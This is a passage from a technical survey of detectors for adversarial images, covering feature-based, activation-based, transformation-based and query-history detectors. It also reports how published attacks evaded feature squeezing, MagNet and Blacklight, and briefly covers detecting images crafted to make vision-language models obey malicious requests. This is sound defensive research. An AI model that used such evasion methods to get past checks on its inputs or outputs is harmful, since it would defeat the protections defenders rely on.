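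| Gradient | 39 | Mean, standard deviation and entropy of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels; a 36-bin histogram of their directions |
| Edge and texture | 2 | Density of edges; average response to a bank of texture filters |
| Distribution distance | 1 | MMD between the image and a reference set of normal images |

"Gradient" here means the change in brightness across the image, not the classifier's gradients. High frequencies are fine detail, such as sharp changes from one pixel to the next. Even adversarial perturbations that a person can't see tend to add energy at these frequencies.

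A small classifier then labels the 51 numbers as clean or adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a smooth boundary between the two groups; a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units; and XGBoost, which summed the outputs of 100 shallow decision trees. Unlike PixelDefend, all three need adversarial examples to train on. The researchers took these from three attacks, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and from DAmageNet, an existing set of adversarial ImageNet images. For each of these four sources, they used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images, with 60% for training and 20% for testing.

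When FeatureLens was trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. With XGBoost, it reached at least 99.5% on every attack. A rival detector that uses the image classifier's activations reached 98.1% to 98.9%, so FeatureLens did slightly better without access to the image classifier.

The more useful test is on attacks that the detector hasn't seen. These are the average accuracies, in percent, after training on a single attack:

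| Trained on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.58 | 93.15 | 92.43 |
| PGD | 97.29 | 95.18 | 94.72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.95 | 94.60 | 95.49 |
| DAmageNet | 97.91 | 93.77 | 98.08 |

The SVM has a higher average accuracy than XGBoost, at 96.9% against about 95.2%, but XGBoost has the higher AUC, and Yang and colleagues call it the best overall. The averages include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, so they don't measure performance on unseen attacks alone. Leaving that set out makes little difference where separate scores are available to check. The two rival detectors averaged between 82% and 86%.

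The worst case was the neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its accuracy was 86.17%, but its AUC was 99.19%. The scores separated clean and adversarial images well, so the threshold must have been in the wrong place. Most of the errors were probably missed attacks, since the clean images don't depend on the attack. A defender could avoid much of this drop in accuracy by setting the threshold on clean images, as with PixelDefend, instead of keeping the one from training.

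Even the most accurate detectors would raise many false alarms where attacks are rare. XGBoost's accuracy on FGSM was 99.75%. If its errors were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, its false positive rate would be 0.25%. With 1 adversarial image in 10,000, the clinic would get about 25 false alarms for each true alarm.

Yang and colleagues also tested detection on images designed to make a vision-language model (a chatbot that accepts pictures) obey malicious requests. Accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker could change the image without limit, 92.4% at $\varepsilon = 32/255$ and 86.8% at 16/255, which is still twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Accuracy seems to depend on the perturbation's size here too. The experiments didn't include query attacks such as Square Attack, whose blocks and stripes might affect these features quite differently.

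FeatureLens lets a person see why it flagged an image. XGBoost relied most on the share of energy in the middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum and one bin of the direction histogram. Cutting the 51 features to the 37 most useful reduced performance by about 5%.

The paper's theoretical argument is much weaker than its experiments. According to one theorem, if an attack moves an image's features far enough, some linear classifier separates the original from the altered image. But this is true of any two different points. The proof also builds the classifier from the difference between the two images, and a defender never has the original. A useful theorem would have to show that a single classifier works for all images.

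### Mahalanobis distance

The vendor can apply the same idea to activations. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of one layer, $\mu_c$ their average over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within a class and which of them vary together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

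Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This score is closely related to the principal-component approach. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the squared displacement along each principal component by the variance of clean images along that component. Suppose the variance is 4 along one component and 0.01 along another. Moving the activations 1 unit from the class average adds 0.25 to the score along the first component and 100 along the second, while ordinary squared distance would add 1 in both cases.

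Lee and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the activations for each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Under that assumption, the quadratic term $f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels and the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This shows that a softmax classifier is compatible with Gaussian activations, but not that real activations are Gaussian. Still, assigning images to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using the softmax, which suggests that the assumption is close to true.

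They made two additions to the plain score. The first computes a distance $d_\ell$ at every layer and combines them as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell d_\ell(x)$. The second changes the image slightly before measuring, in the direction that reduces its distance, which is like FGSM in reverse. Both helped a great deal on a related task, recognising that photographs of house numbers don't belong in CIFAR-10. With 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, the plain score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, and the version with both additions caught 96.4%. Both additions require more access to the classifier, since the first uses activations from many layers and the second uses gradients.

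The detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a 5% false positive rate. The means and covariance come from clean images alone, but a small logistic regression sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ using validation examples that include attacks. Lee and colleagues report that a detector tuned only on FGSM also worked on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

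Ma and colleagues developed the detector that Lee and colleagues used as their main comparison, which caught 82.9% of the same Carlini-Wagner attacks. It measures how the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The exponent, 2 or 3, is the dimension. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, generalises this to any cloud of points. If $F(r)$ is the probability that another data point lies within distance $r$, then

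$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

In practice, the detector estimates it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean examples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimated dimension is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four at distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. In high dimensions most of the volume of a ball is near its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

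Clean images lie close to a low-dimensional sheet, as in the dimpled manifold account. An attacker can change every pixel, so the altered image usually ends up slightly off the sheet, and its neighbours tend to come from several parts of the data. Ma and colleagues therefore expected adversarial images to have a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and found that they did, especially in the deeper layers. They also constructed an example in which a clean and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, so density measures couldn't tell them apart. The estimated LID was 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

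The detector computes an estimate at each layer and feeds these estimates to a classifier trained on adversarial, clean and noisy images. The noisy images carry random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation and are labelled harmless, so the classifier learns not to flag noise, whereas PixelDefend does flag it. Samples of only 100 images, with 20 neighbours per image, were enough to separate the groups. The method generally beat earlier measures on five attacks and three datasets. It needs adversarial examples for training, though Ma and colleagues found signs that training on a simple attack can help detect more complex ones.

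Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under conditions that the original experiments had left out. They report limitations when the attacker varies the confidence of the adversarial examples, which a Carlini-Wagner attacker can do by changing $\kappa$. They also found LID ineffective against examples made on a different network, which is a serious gap because an attacker with a substitute model makes examples this way.

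### Subset scanning and effective paths

The detectors above combine all of a layer's activations into one number, which can hide an attack that affects only a few of them. To find the affected group, subset scanning first gives each activation a p-value, the share of clean images in which that activation was at least as extreme. In a clean image with 1,000 activations, about 10 should have p-values of 0.01 or less. If 40 do, the image is suspicious, even though none of those activations would be enough evidence on its own.

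The detector then searches for the group $S$ with the greatest excess of small p-values. With $N$ activations in the group and $N_\alpha$ p-values of at most $\alpha$, one common score is

$$\max_{\alpha}\; N \cdot \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\frac{N_\alpha}{N},\, \alpha\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the observed share is from the expected one. A thousand activations form $2^{1000}$ possible groups, but for a given $\alpha$ the best group always consists of the activations with the smallest p-values. Sorting them reduces the search to at most 1,000 groups. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, so it isn't tied to a particular attack, but it can only find attacks that leave some activations unusual. Researchers have also compared it and PixelDefend directly with surrogates.

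Qiu, Leng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, look at the connections between neurons instead. They trace which connections led to a prediction, as follows:

1. Start from the output neuron of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each of its inputs by the corresponding weight, and keep the smallest set of connections that supplies at least half of the neuron's value.
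3. Repeat this for every neuron at the other end of those connections, layer by layer, back to the image.

The result is the image's effective path. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. If $S$ is the set of connections in the image's path and $\tilde S_c$ the set for the predicted class, the similarity is

$$J = \frac{|S \cap \tilde S_c|}{|S|}$$

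$J$ was almost always 1 for clean MNIST digits and mostly lower for adversarial ones, because the network had reached the adversarial label through connections that the class doesn't normally use. The detector also traces a path from the second-ranked class. In an adversarial image, that class is often the correct one, so the path's similarity tends to be higher than in a clean image. The detector combines the two similarities in a weighted sum over layers.

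The AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for a small network on MNIST. On ImageNet, it was about 0.85 for AlexNet and 0.88 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for BIM. Those ImageNet values are too low for a detector with few false alarms. Qiu and colleagues pooled the adversarial examples from every attack and trained on 10% of them, so the main results are for known attacks. In a separate experiment, they added attacks to the training set one at a time, and the detector still performed well on attacks not yet included. Tracing a full path through ResNet-50 took 68 seconds per image, but tracing only the last few layers, which contain most of the information, took 0.83 seconds.

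### A recent comparison

In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the covariance in the Mahalanobis distance more carefully. Lee's version uses the same covariance for all classes and is sensitive to bad data, such as tampered images in the supposedly clean collection. Zhang and colleagues let the covariance differ between classes, with a shared component, and discard outliers while fitting. One variant drops whole images by searching for the most compact subset, defined as the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The other drops individual activation values.

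In simulations, the joint method helped when a quarter of the data points were corrupt. For four groups of 500 points each, its covariance estimate had a relative error of about 0.41, while separate robust estimates for each group had errors between 0.92 and 76. But when half the points were corrupt, the joint method's error rose to about 113, and the separate estimates did far better in four of the five groups.

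The gains on real images were mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with LID and Lee's method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and on ImageNet images altered by Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model. Their detector matched or beat the older methods in easier cases, such as CIFAR-10 under FGSM and BIM, but did worse than Lee's method on CIFAR-100 under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. They suggest that the covariance estimates became unstable, which is plausible because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while Lee's single matrix can draw on all 50,000.

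### Borrowing another network's activations

Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as black-box because the activations can come from any accessible network. The clinic could download an open network, run its own clean images through it to get the means and covariance, and then compute each new image's distance without querying the vendor's classifier.

The difficulty is that the attacker designed the perturbation for a different network. If $h$ denotes the open network's activations, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes them by roughly

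$$h(x+\delta) - h(x) \approx J_h(x)\,\delta$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the pixels. The attacker chose $\delta$ to have a large effect on the vendor's classifier, and it has a large effect on $h$ only if the two networks are sensitive to similar changes. Otherwise the open network may react no more than it would to random noise, and the image will look normal.

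How often an attack changes the output of other networks probably depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the faintest attacks barely changed it, while nearly all of the larger ones had a clear effect. The other networks were near-copies of the target, and an open network with a different architecture and training data would probably react less. The experiments also measured only outputs, and attacks might be easier to detect in inner layers.

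Zhang and colleagues' results don't settle the question because they took activations from a ResNet, and the classifiers under attack were mainly ResNets and DenseNets, which have similar designs. The closest evidence against the workaround is Lu's finding that LID fails on examples made for another network. In that experiment, the defender could at least read the activations of the network the attacker wanted to fool, whereas the clinic would be reading a network that the attack may not have fooled.

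## Detectors that alter the image and compare the classifier's answers

A defender can test the vendor's classifier itself by sending it the image and then a copy with a small change that wouldn't matter to a person, such as a slight blur. If the two answers differ a lot, the image is suspicious. This avoids relying on another network, whose activations may look normal if the attack fooled only the vendor's classifier. The test takes only a few ordinary queries, so the clinic can do it too.

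These detectors assume that small changes to an image are more likely to change the classifier's label if the image is adversarial. The attacker tunes the perturbation to one classifier pixel by pixel, so blurring the image or rounding its pixel values may destroy the perturbation's effect, while the shapes that identify a clean image survive. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary PGD examples usually kept their wrong label under small transformations, which suggests that the assumption holds only sometimes.

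### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work. Their detector removes some of it:

1. Query the classifier with the original image $x$ and record its probabilities $g(x)$.
2. Make a copy with fewer colours. To keep $i$ bits per value, multiply each pixel value by $2^i - 1$, round it, and divide by $2^i - 1$ again. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white.
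3. Make another copy by smoothing the original with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
4. Query the classifier with each copy $s(x)$ and take the largest $L_1$ distance from the original probabilities:

$$d(x) = \max_s \sum_i \big|g(x)_i - g(s(x))_i\big|$$

5. Flag the image if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean images exceed.

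Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, and the median filter removes large changes to a few. For colour images, Xu and colleagues add a third copy, in which each patch becomes an average of similar patches from a wider area.

Suppose the clinic's classifier has three classes and an attacker has disguised a melanoma as a harmless mole:

| Copy | Melanoma | Mole | Other | Distance from original |
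|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | |
| Fewer colours | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.40 |

The score is 1.40, so the detector flags the image if it uses the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The score is twice the probability that moves between classes, so at least 57% has to move for the detector to flag an image. The label can change with less movement than that. For example, if smoothing turned probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 into 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the label would change from mole to melanoma, but the score would be only 1.00.

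Xu and colleagues tested the detector against up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 images for each attack. The attacks did not take the detector into account. It caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Detection rates varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of every kind of Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 55% of BIM images and 21% of FGSM images.

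Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM did better because they make larger changes. That may explain FGSM, but BIM's changes on CIFAR-10 had an average $L_2$ size of 0.37, smaller than the 0.45 or more of the $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attacks. BIM more likely did better because it uses its whole budget to push the image past the class boundary, while a Carlini-Wagner attack stops at a set margin, and an image just past the boundary is easier to push back.

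In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) defeated feature squeezing by including it in the attack. They searched for images that kept the wrong label both before and after smoothing. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they restarted the search from many random points and kept images that also passed the rounding check. This worked on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ change was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for an undefended classifier. Spread evenly over the image, 0.60 is less than 3 brightness levels out of 255. The adversarial images' average suspicion score was 0.17, lower than the 0.23 for clean images, so no threshold could have separated them well.

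Xu and colleagues replied by running this attack on their own MNIST classifier, with a lower threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). It succeeded 68% of the time, or 1% when they limited each pixel's change to 0.3. They also tried varying the rounding cutoff at random, which reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it to 47%, though many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong. The reply doesn't address the CIFAR-10 result and covers only MNIST, where squeezing works best because the digits are already nearly black and white.

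### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) alters the image with an autoencoder trained only on clean images, so it should reproduce a clean image closely and an adversarial one less well. The simplest suspicion score is the reconstruction error, $\|x - ae(x)\|_p$, where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt image. Computing this score needs no queries to the classifier, but it misses small perturbations.

The other score compares the classifier's probabilities for the original, $P$, with those for the rebuilt image, $Q$. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average $M$:

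$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the same class for both images, the divergence is close to zero, which makes smaller differences between the outputs hard to detect. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$ of 10 or 40 before the softmax. A defender who sees only probabilities can do the same by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. With $T = 10$, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 become about 0.67 and 0.33. This fails if the service rounds small probabilities to zero.

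MagNet also classifies the rebuilt image in place of the original, which can correct the label when an attack is too faint for the detectors. In the original results, an attack counts as stopped if MagNet either flags the image or labels it correctly. MagNet stopped at least 92% of the images from each attack on MNIST, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Xu and colleagues tested the detectors alone. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 1.28%, the detectors caught 50% of successful attacks, compared with 62% for feature squeezing. On MNIST, with a false positive rate of 0.40%, they caught 96%, compared with 79% for feature squeezing.

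Meng and Chen knew that an attacker with the autoencoder's weights could defeat MagNet, and accuracy fell to zero in their own test of such an attack. They proposed training eight autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image, which brought accuracy back to about 80%. But their attacker prepared for only one of the eight. The attack succeeded when the defender picked that one, and accuracy was about 92% with any of the other seven, so the average was bound to be about 80%.

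Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own without seeing the defender's 16. They then searched for images that fooled the classifier through all 32 while staying below every detection threshold. These images transferred to the defender's version in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ change on CIFAR-10 grew only from 0.30 to 0.45. Keeping the autoencoders secret therefore gave little protection, because an attacker could train similar ones.

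They also broke APE-GAN, which repairs images with a generative network. The repair increased the average distance from the original images, from 4.3 for the adversarial images to 5.8 for the repaired versions.

### Sliding-mask confidence entropy

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, cover part of the image instead. A dark square moves across it from left to right and top to bottom, and the defender queries the classifier at each position. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$, the score averages the entropy over all $n$ positions:

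$$H(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

Entropy is zero when the classifier assigns all the probability to one class and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default. This default is strict, since probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 already have an entropy of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for 0.99 and 0.01.

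Li and colleagues present the score as a measure of how much the classifier's answers change, including changes of label, but the formula only measures uncertainty at each position. Suppose the classifier is 99% sure of "cat" at half the positions and 99% sure of "dog" at the other half. The score would be about 0.08, and the detector would accept the image. Averaging the probabilities over all positions before taking the entropy would give a score of about 1, and the detector would flag the image. Li and colleagues' formula also gives high scores to clean images that the classifier is unsure about.

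The experiments used CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compared the scores on 1,800 clean test images and 200 adversarial images from each of nine attacks. They then measured detection on ten attacks. The results below are for a 7-by-7 square and a ResNet-18 classifier that was 96% accurate. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

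| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| Pixle | 96% | 18% | 89.0% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| FFGSM | 86% | 22% | 82.0% |
| PIFGSMPP | 83% | 25% | 79.0% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| OnePixel | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

These false positive rates are far too high for the clinic. If 1 image in 10,000 were adversarial, the detector at the FGSM setting would raise about 2,400 false alarms for each adversarial image it caught. The table also overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, they report accuracy above 75% for most attacks, but lower for BIM and OnePixel.

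The size of the square made a modest difference. The 7-by-7 square was the most accurate on six of the ten attacks and a 3-by-3 square on the other four, while a 9-by-9 square was never the best. The classifier's accuracy mattered more. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, the detector's average accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, because the weaker classifier also gave uncertain predictions on clean images. With similarly weak ResNet-50 and VGG-11 classifiers, the detector averaged 70% and 73%.

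Li and colleagues compare their detector's 76% on PGD with about 47% for adversarial training, but these numbers measure different things. The 76% is the share of images that the detector correctly sorted into clean and adversarial, where guessing would give 50%, while the 47% is the share of adversarial images that the robust classifier resisted.

They didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. The method He's team used against smoothing should also work here, since an attacker can search for an image whose masked copies all get a confident wrong label too. Even without such an attack, BIM, PGD and APGD images had entropy scores close to those of clean images.

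### Rebuilding or checking the image with newer models

Diffusion models, which are generative models trained to remove noise from images, can replace MagNet's autoencoder. A defender can add noise to a suspicious image and then use the model to remove it. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) describes a detector that passes images through a diffusion model and trains a ResNet-50 to tell whether each output came from an adversarial or a clean image. Unlike MagNet, this detector needs adversarial examples for training.

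MagNet's weakness remains even with a better generator. *ADBM* (2024) reports a stronger test of DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before classification. Earlier attackers had struggled to compute gradients through DiffPure's many steps. The stronger attack used the full gradient and many runs to average out the defence's randomness, and it reduced accuracy from 90% on clean images to 46%.

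*MirrorCheck* (2024) protects models that describe images in words. The defender gives the description to an image generator and compares the new image with the original. If an attack has changed the description, the two images should look different. The paper also describes an attack on this check that searches for an image matching both the false description and the image generated from it.

For the clinic, the most suitable successor is the detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026). CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so that a picture is close to a sentence describing it. The detector measures the image's similarity to ten phrases, such as "An image with noise". It combines the ten similarities into one score, using the direction in which they vary most across 200 clean images. It takes about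 9 milliseconds per image and never queries the classifier.

The attacks in these experiments targeted four ordinary classifiers, and the results suggest that a perturbation designed for one network is often detectable with another. Even a simpler version of the detector, based on distance in CLIP's space, had an AUC of 94% for FGSM, 89% for PGD and 85% for Square Attack, all with a budget of 8/255. Its AUC was only 66% for Carlini-Wagner and 67% for DeepFool, which make smaller changes and were also the hardest to detect with the ten phrases. One phrase separated the images poorly despite meaning nearly the same as the others, so a defender probably needs some adversarial examples to choose phrases that work.

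The best documented successor is the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), although it protects CLIP itself rather than a separate classifier. It compares the image and three slightly altered copies, made by shifting, blurring or changing the contrast, with a set of general phrases. A small network then uses 43 numbers summarising the responses to decide whether the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74% of PGD attacks at a 5% false positive rate when it used only the similarities to groups of phrases. Adding the comparison with altered copies raised this to 88%, and the full set of features reached 93%.

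After training on PGD alone, the detector had an AUC of 90% to nearly 100% on four other attacks. When the attacker took the detector into account, the average AUC fell to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Under the same conditions, the Mahalanobis and LID detectors scored between 65% and 73%.

### The cost in queries, and what labels alone can show

These methods differ greatly in cost. The table counts all queries to the classifier, including the one that gets the label, for a CIFAR-10 image:

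| Method | Queries per image | If the classifier returns only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 | Each copy either keeps the label or changes it |
| MagNet | 2 | Reconstruction error still works; divergence becomes a yes-or-no test |
| Sliding mask, 7 by 7 | 17 to 677 | Entropy is always zero; the defender can count changed labels instead |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 1 | No effect |

The sliding mask needs 676 masked copies if the square moves one pixel at a time, or 16 if it moves by its own width. A clinic with 1,000 images a day would make 4,000 queries with feature squeezing and up to 677,000 with the mask. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces a similar computational load for vision-language models by working in stages. It first uses a little computation to check how consistent the image is under changes that preserve its content. In harder cases it looks for discrepancies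 between numerical representations of text. It uses a large language model only when necessary, and most clean images never reach that stage.

Feature squeezing is less effective without probabilities because the defender can no longer adjust the threshold. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the 2-by-2 median filter gave the correct label for 77% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so checking for a changed label would catch many attacks. But the same filter lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it changed the label of at least 5.5% of them. A defender who had probabilities could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, though this would also lower the detection rate. With labels alone, the defender can only use a gentler filter or require several altered copies to disagree with the original, and each additional copy requires another query.

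## Detectors that watch the sequence of queries

The detectors described so far judge one image at a time. But an attacker who relies on queries usually sends many nearly identical images before finding one that works, because the attack locates the class boundary by making small changes. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that on ImageNet, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. A detector that stores past queries can therefore look for an attack in progress without working out whether any one image would fool the classifier. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares allowing unlimited queries to letting someone guess an account's password by brute force.

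The vendor is usually best placed to run such a detector, because it receives every query. The clinic could monitor only the photographs that patients upload through its own app.

### Stateful detection

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It keeps a separate history for each account and works as follows:

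1. Use a neural network, the encoder $E$, to turn each incoming image $x$ into 256 numbers.
2. Find the $k = 50$ nearest encodings in the account's history, and average their distances from the new one:

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|_2$$

3. Flag the query if this average is below a threshold. Otherwise, add the encoding to the history.
4. After an alarm, clear the history and ban the account. The ban can come a random number of queries later, to hide which query triggered it.

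The encoder is there because an attacker can increase the pixel distance a lot just by brightening the image. The researchers trained the encoder on pairs of images, with the loss

$$\|E(x_i)-E(x_p)\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2-\|E(x_j)-E(x_n)\|_2^2\big)$$

Here $x_p$ is a slightly rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copy of $x_i$, while $x_j$ and $x_n$ are different images. The first term pulls $x_i$ and $x_p$ together, and the second pushes $x_j$ and $x_n$ apart until the distance between them is at least $m$.

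Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them all in random order. At that rate, a clinic sending 1,000 images a day would trigger about one false alarm a day, which is a lot if each one leads to a ban. The rate is probably lower while the history of queries is short.

They tested the detector against the Boundary Attack, a label-only attack that follows the class boundary, much as HopSkipJump does. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 14,720 queries on average. The first 50 fill the history, and the 51st is close enough to them to trigger an alarm. The attacker then opens a new account with an empty history and continues. At one alarm per 51 queries, the attack should trigger about 289 alarms, and the researchers counted 288. The queries would cost about $22 at $1.50 per 1,000, while new accounts at $5 each would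 add $1,440, so the strength of the defence depends on the price of an account.

The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query before sending it. The most effective disguise was an autoencoder trained to make the image look different while keeping its label. With it, another label-only attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms. A simpler detector that used pixel distance instead of an encoder raised only 12.

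The encodings take little storage. Each is 512 bytes, and Google's vision service would accept at most 10.8 million queries from one customer in 100 hours, so storing all of their encodings would take 5.5 GB.

### Blacklight

Li and colleagues assume that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Blacklight therefore keeps one history for all users, and it replaces encodings with hashes to make searching faster. A hash function turns a piece of data into a fixed-length number. Identical pieces give the same number, while even slightly different ones give unrelated numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure is:

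1. Sort the 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 levels wide.
2. Slide a window of 20 consecutive values along the image, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 windows.
3. Hash each window together with a secret random value.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

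Most small changes leave a pixel value in the same bin. If an attacker changes every pixel value by half a level on average, about 1% of the values move into another bin. If those values are scattered at random, a window of 20 values stays intact with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. About 41 of the 50 hashes should match, so Blacklight flags the image. With changes of 4 levels, about 8% of the values change bins and only 19% of the windows stay intact. About 9 hashes should match, so Blacklight doesn't flag the image.

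Li and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 against both detectors:

| | Stateful detection | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| History | Separate for each account | Shared by all accounts |
| Storage per query | 512 bytes | 1,600 bytes |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Average queries before the first alarm | 52 to 54 | 2 to 6, or 28 for the Boundary Attack |
| Share of attack queries flagged | 1.0% to 1.8% | 96.4% to 99.6%, or 68.8% for the Boundary Attack |
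| Success rate if the attacker continues after alarms | 78% to 100% | 0% |

Stateful detection flags few queries, largely because it is designed to clear its history after each alarm, which limits it to at most about one flag per 51 queries. That is enough if a ban stops the attacker, but not if the attacker has another account ready. Blacklight rejects each flagged query instead of banning anyone, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

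Blacklight's fingerprints take up less than 2 GB per million queries, and searching them takes barely any longer as the history grows. The vendor can delete the history every day to save space. An attacker could then send queries until one is rejected, wait for the next deletion and continue, but the fastest such attack would take about three years.

### Attacks adjusted to the detector

Each rejection tells the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to adjust the spacing of the queries in six known attacks. Blacklight had stopped every unmodified attack. After the adjustment, these were the success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack:

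| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Queries | ImageNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

NES and Square used scores, and the other four attacks used only labels. Evading Blacklight usually added less than a dollar to the cost of an attack, and about $18 in the worst case. Li and colleagues had tested attackers that disguised their queries with noise and image transformations, but those attackers didn't learn from rejections in this way.

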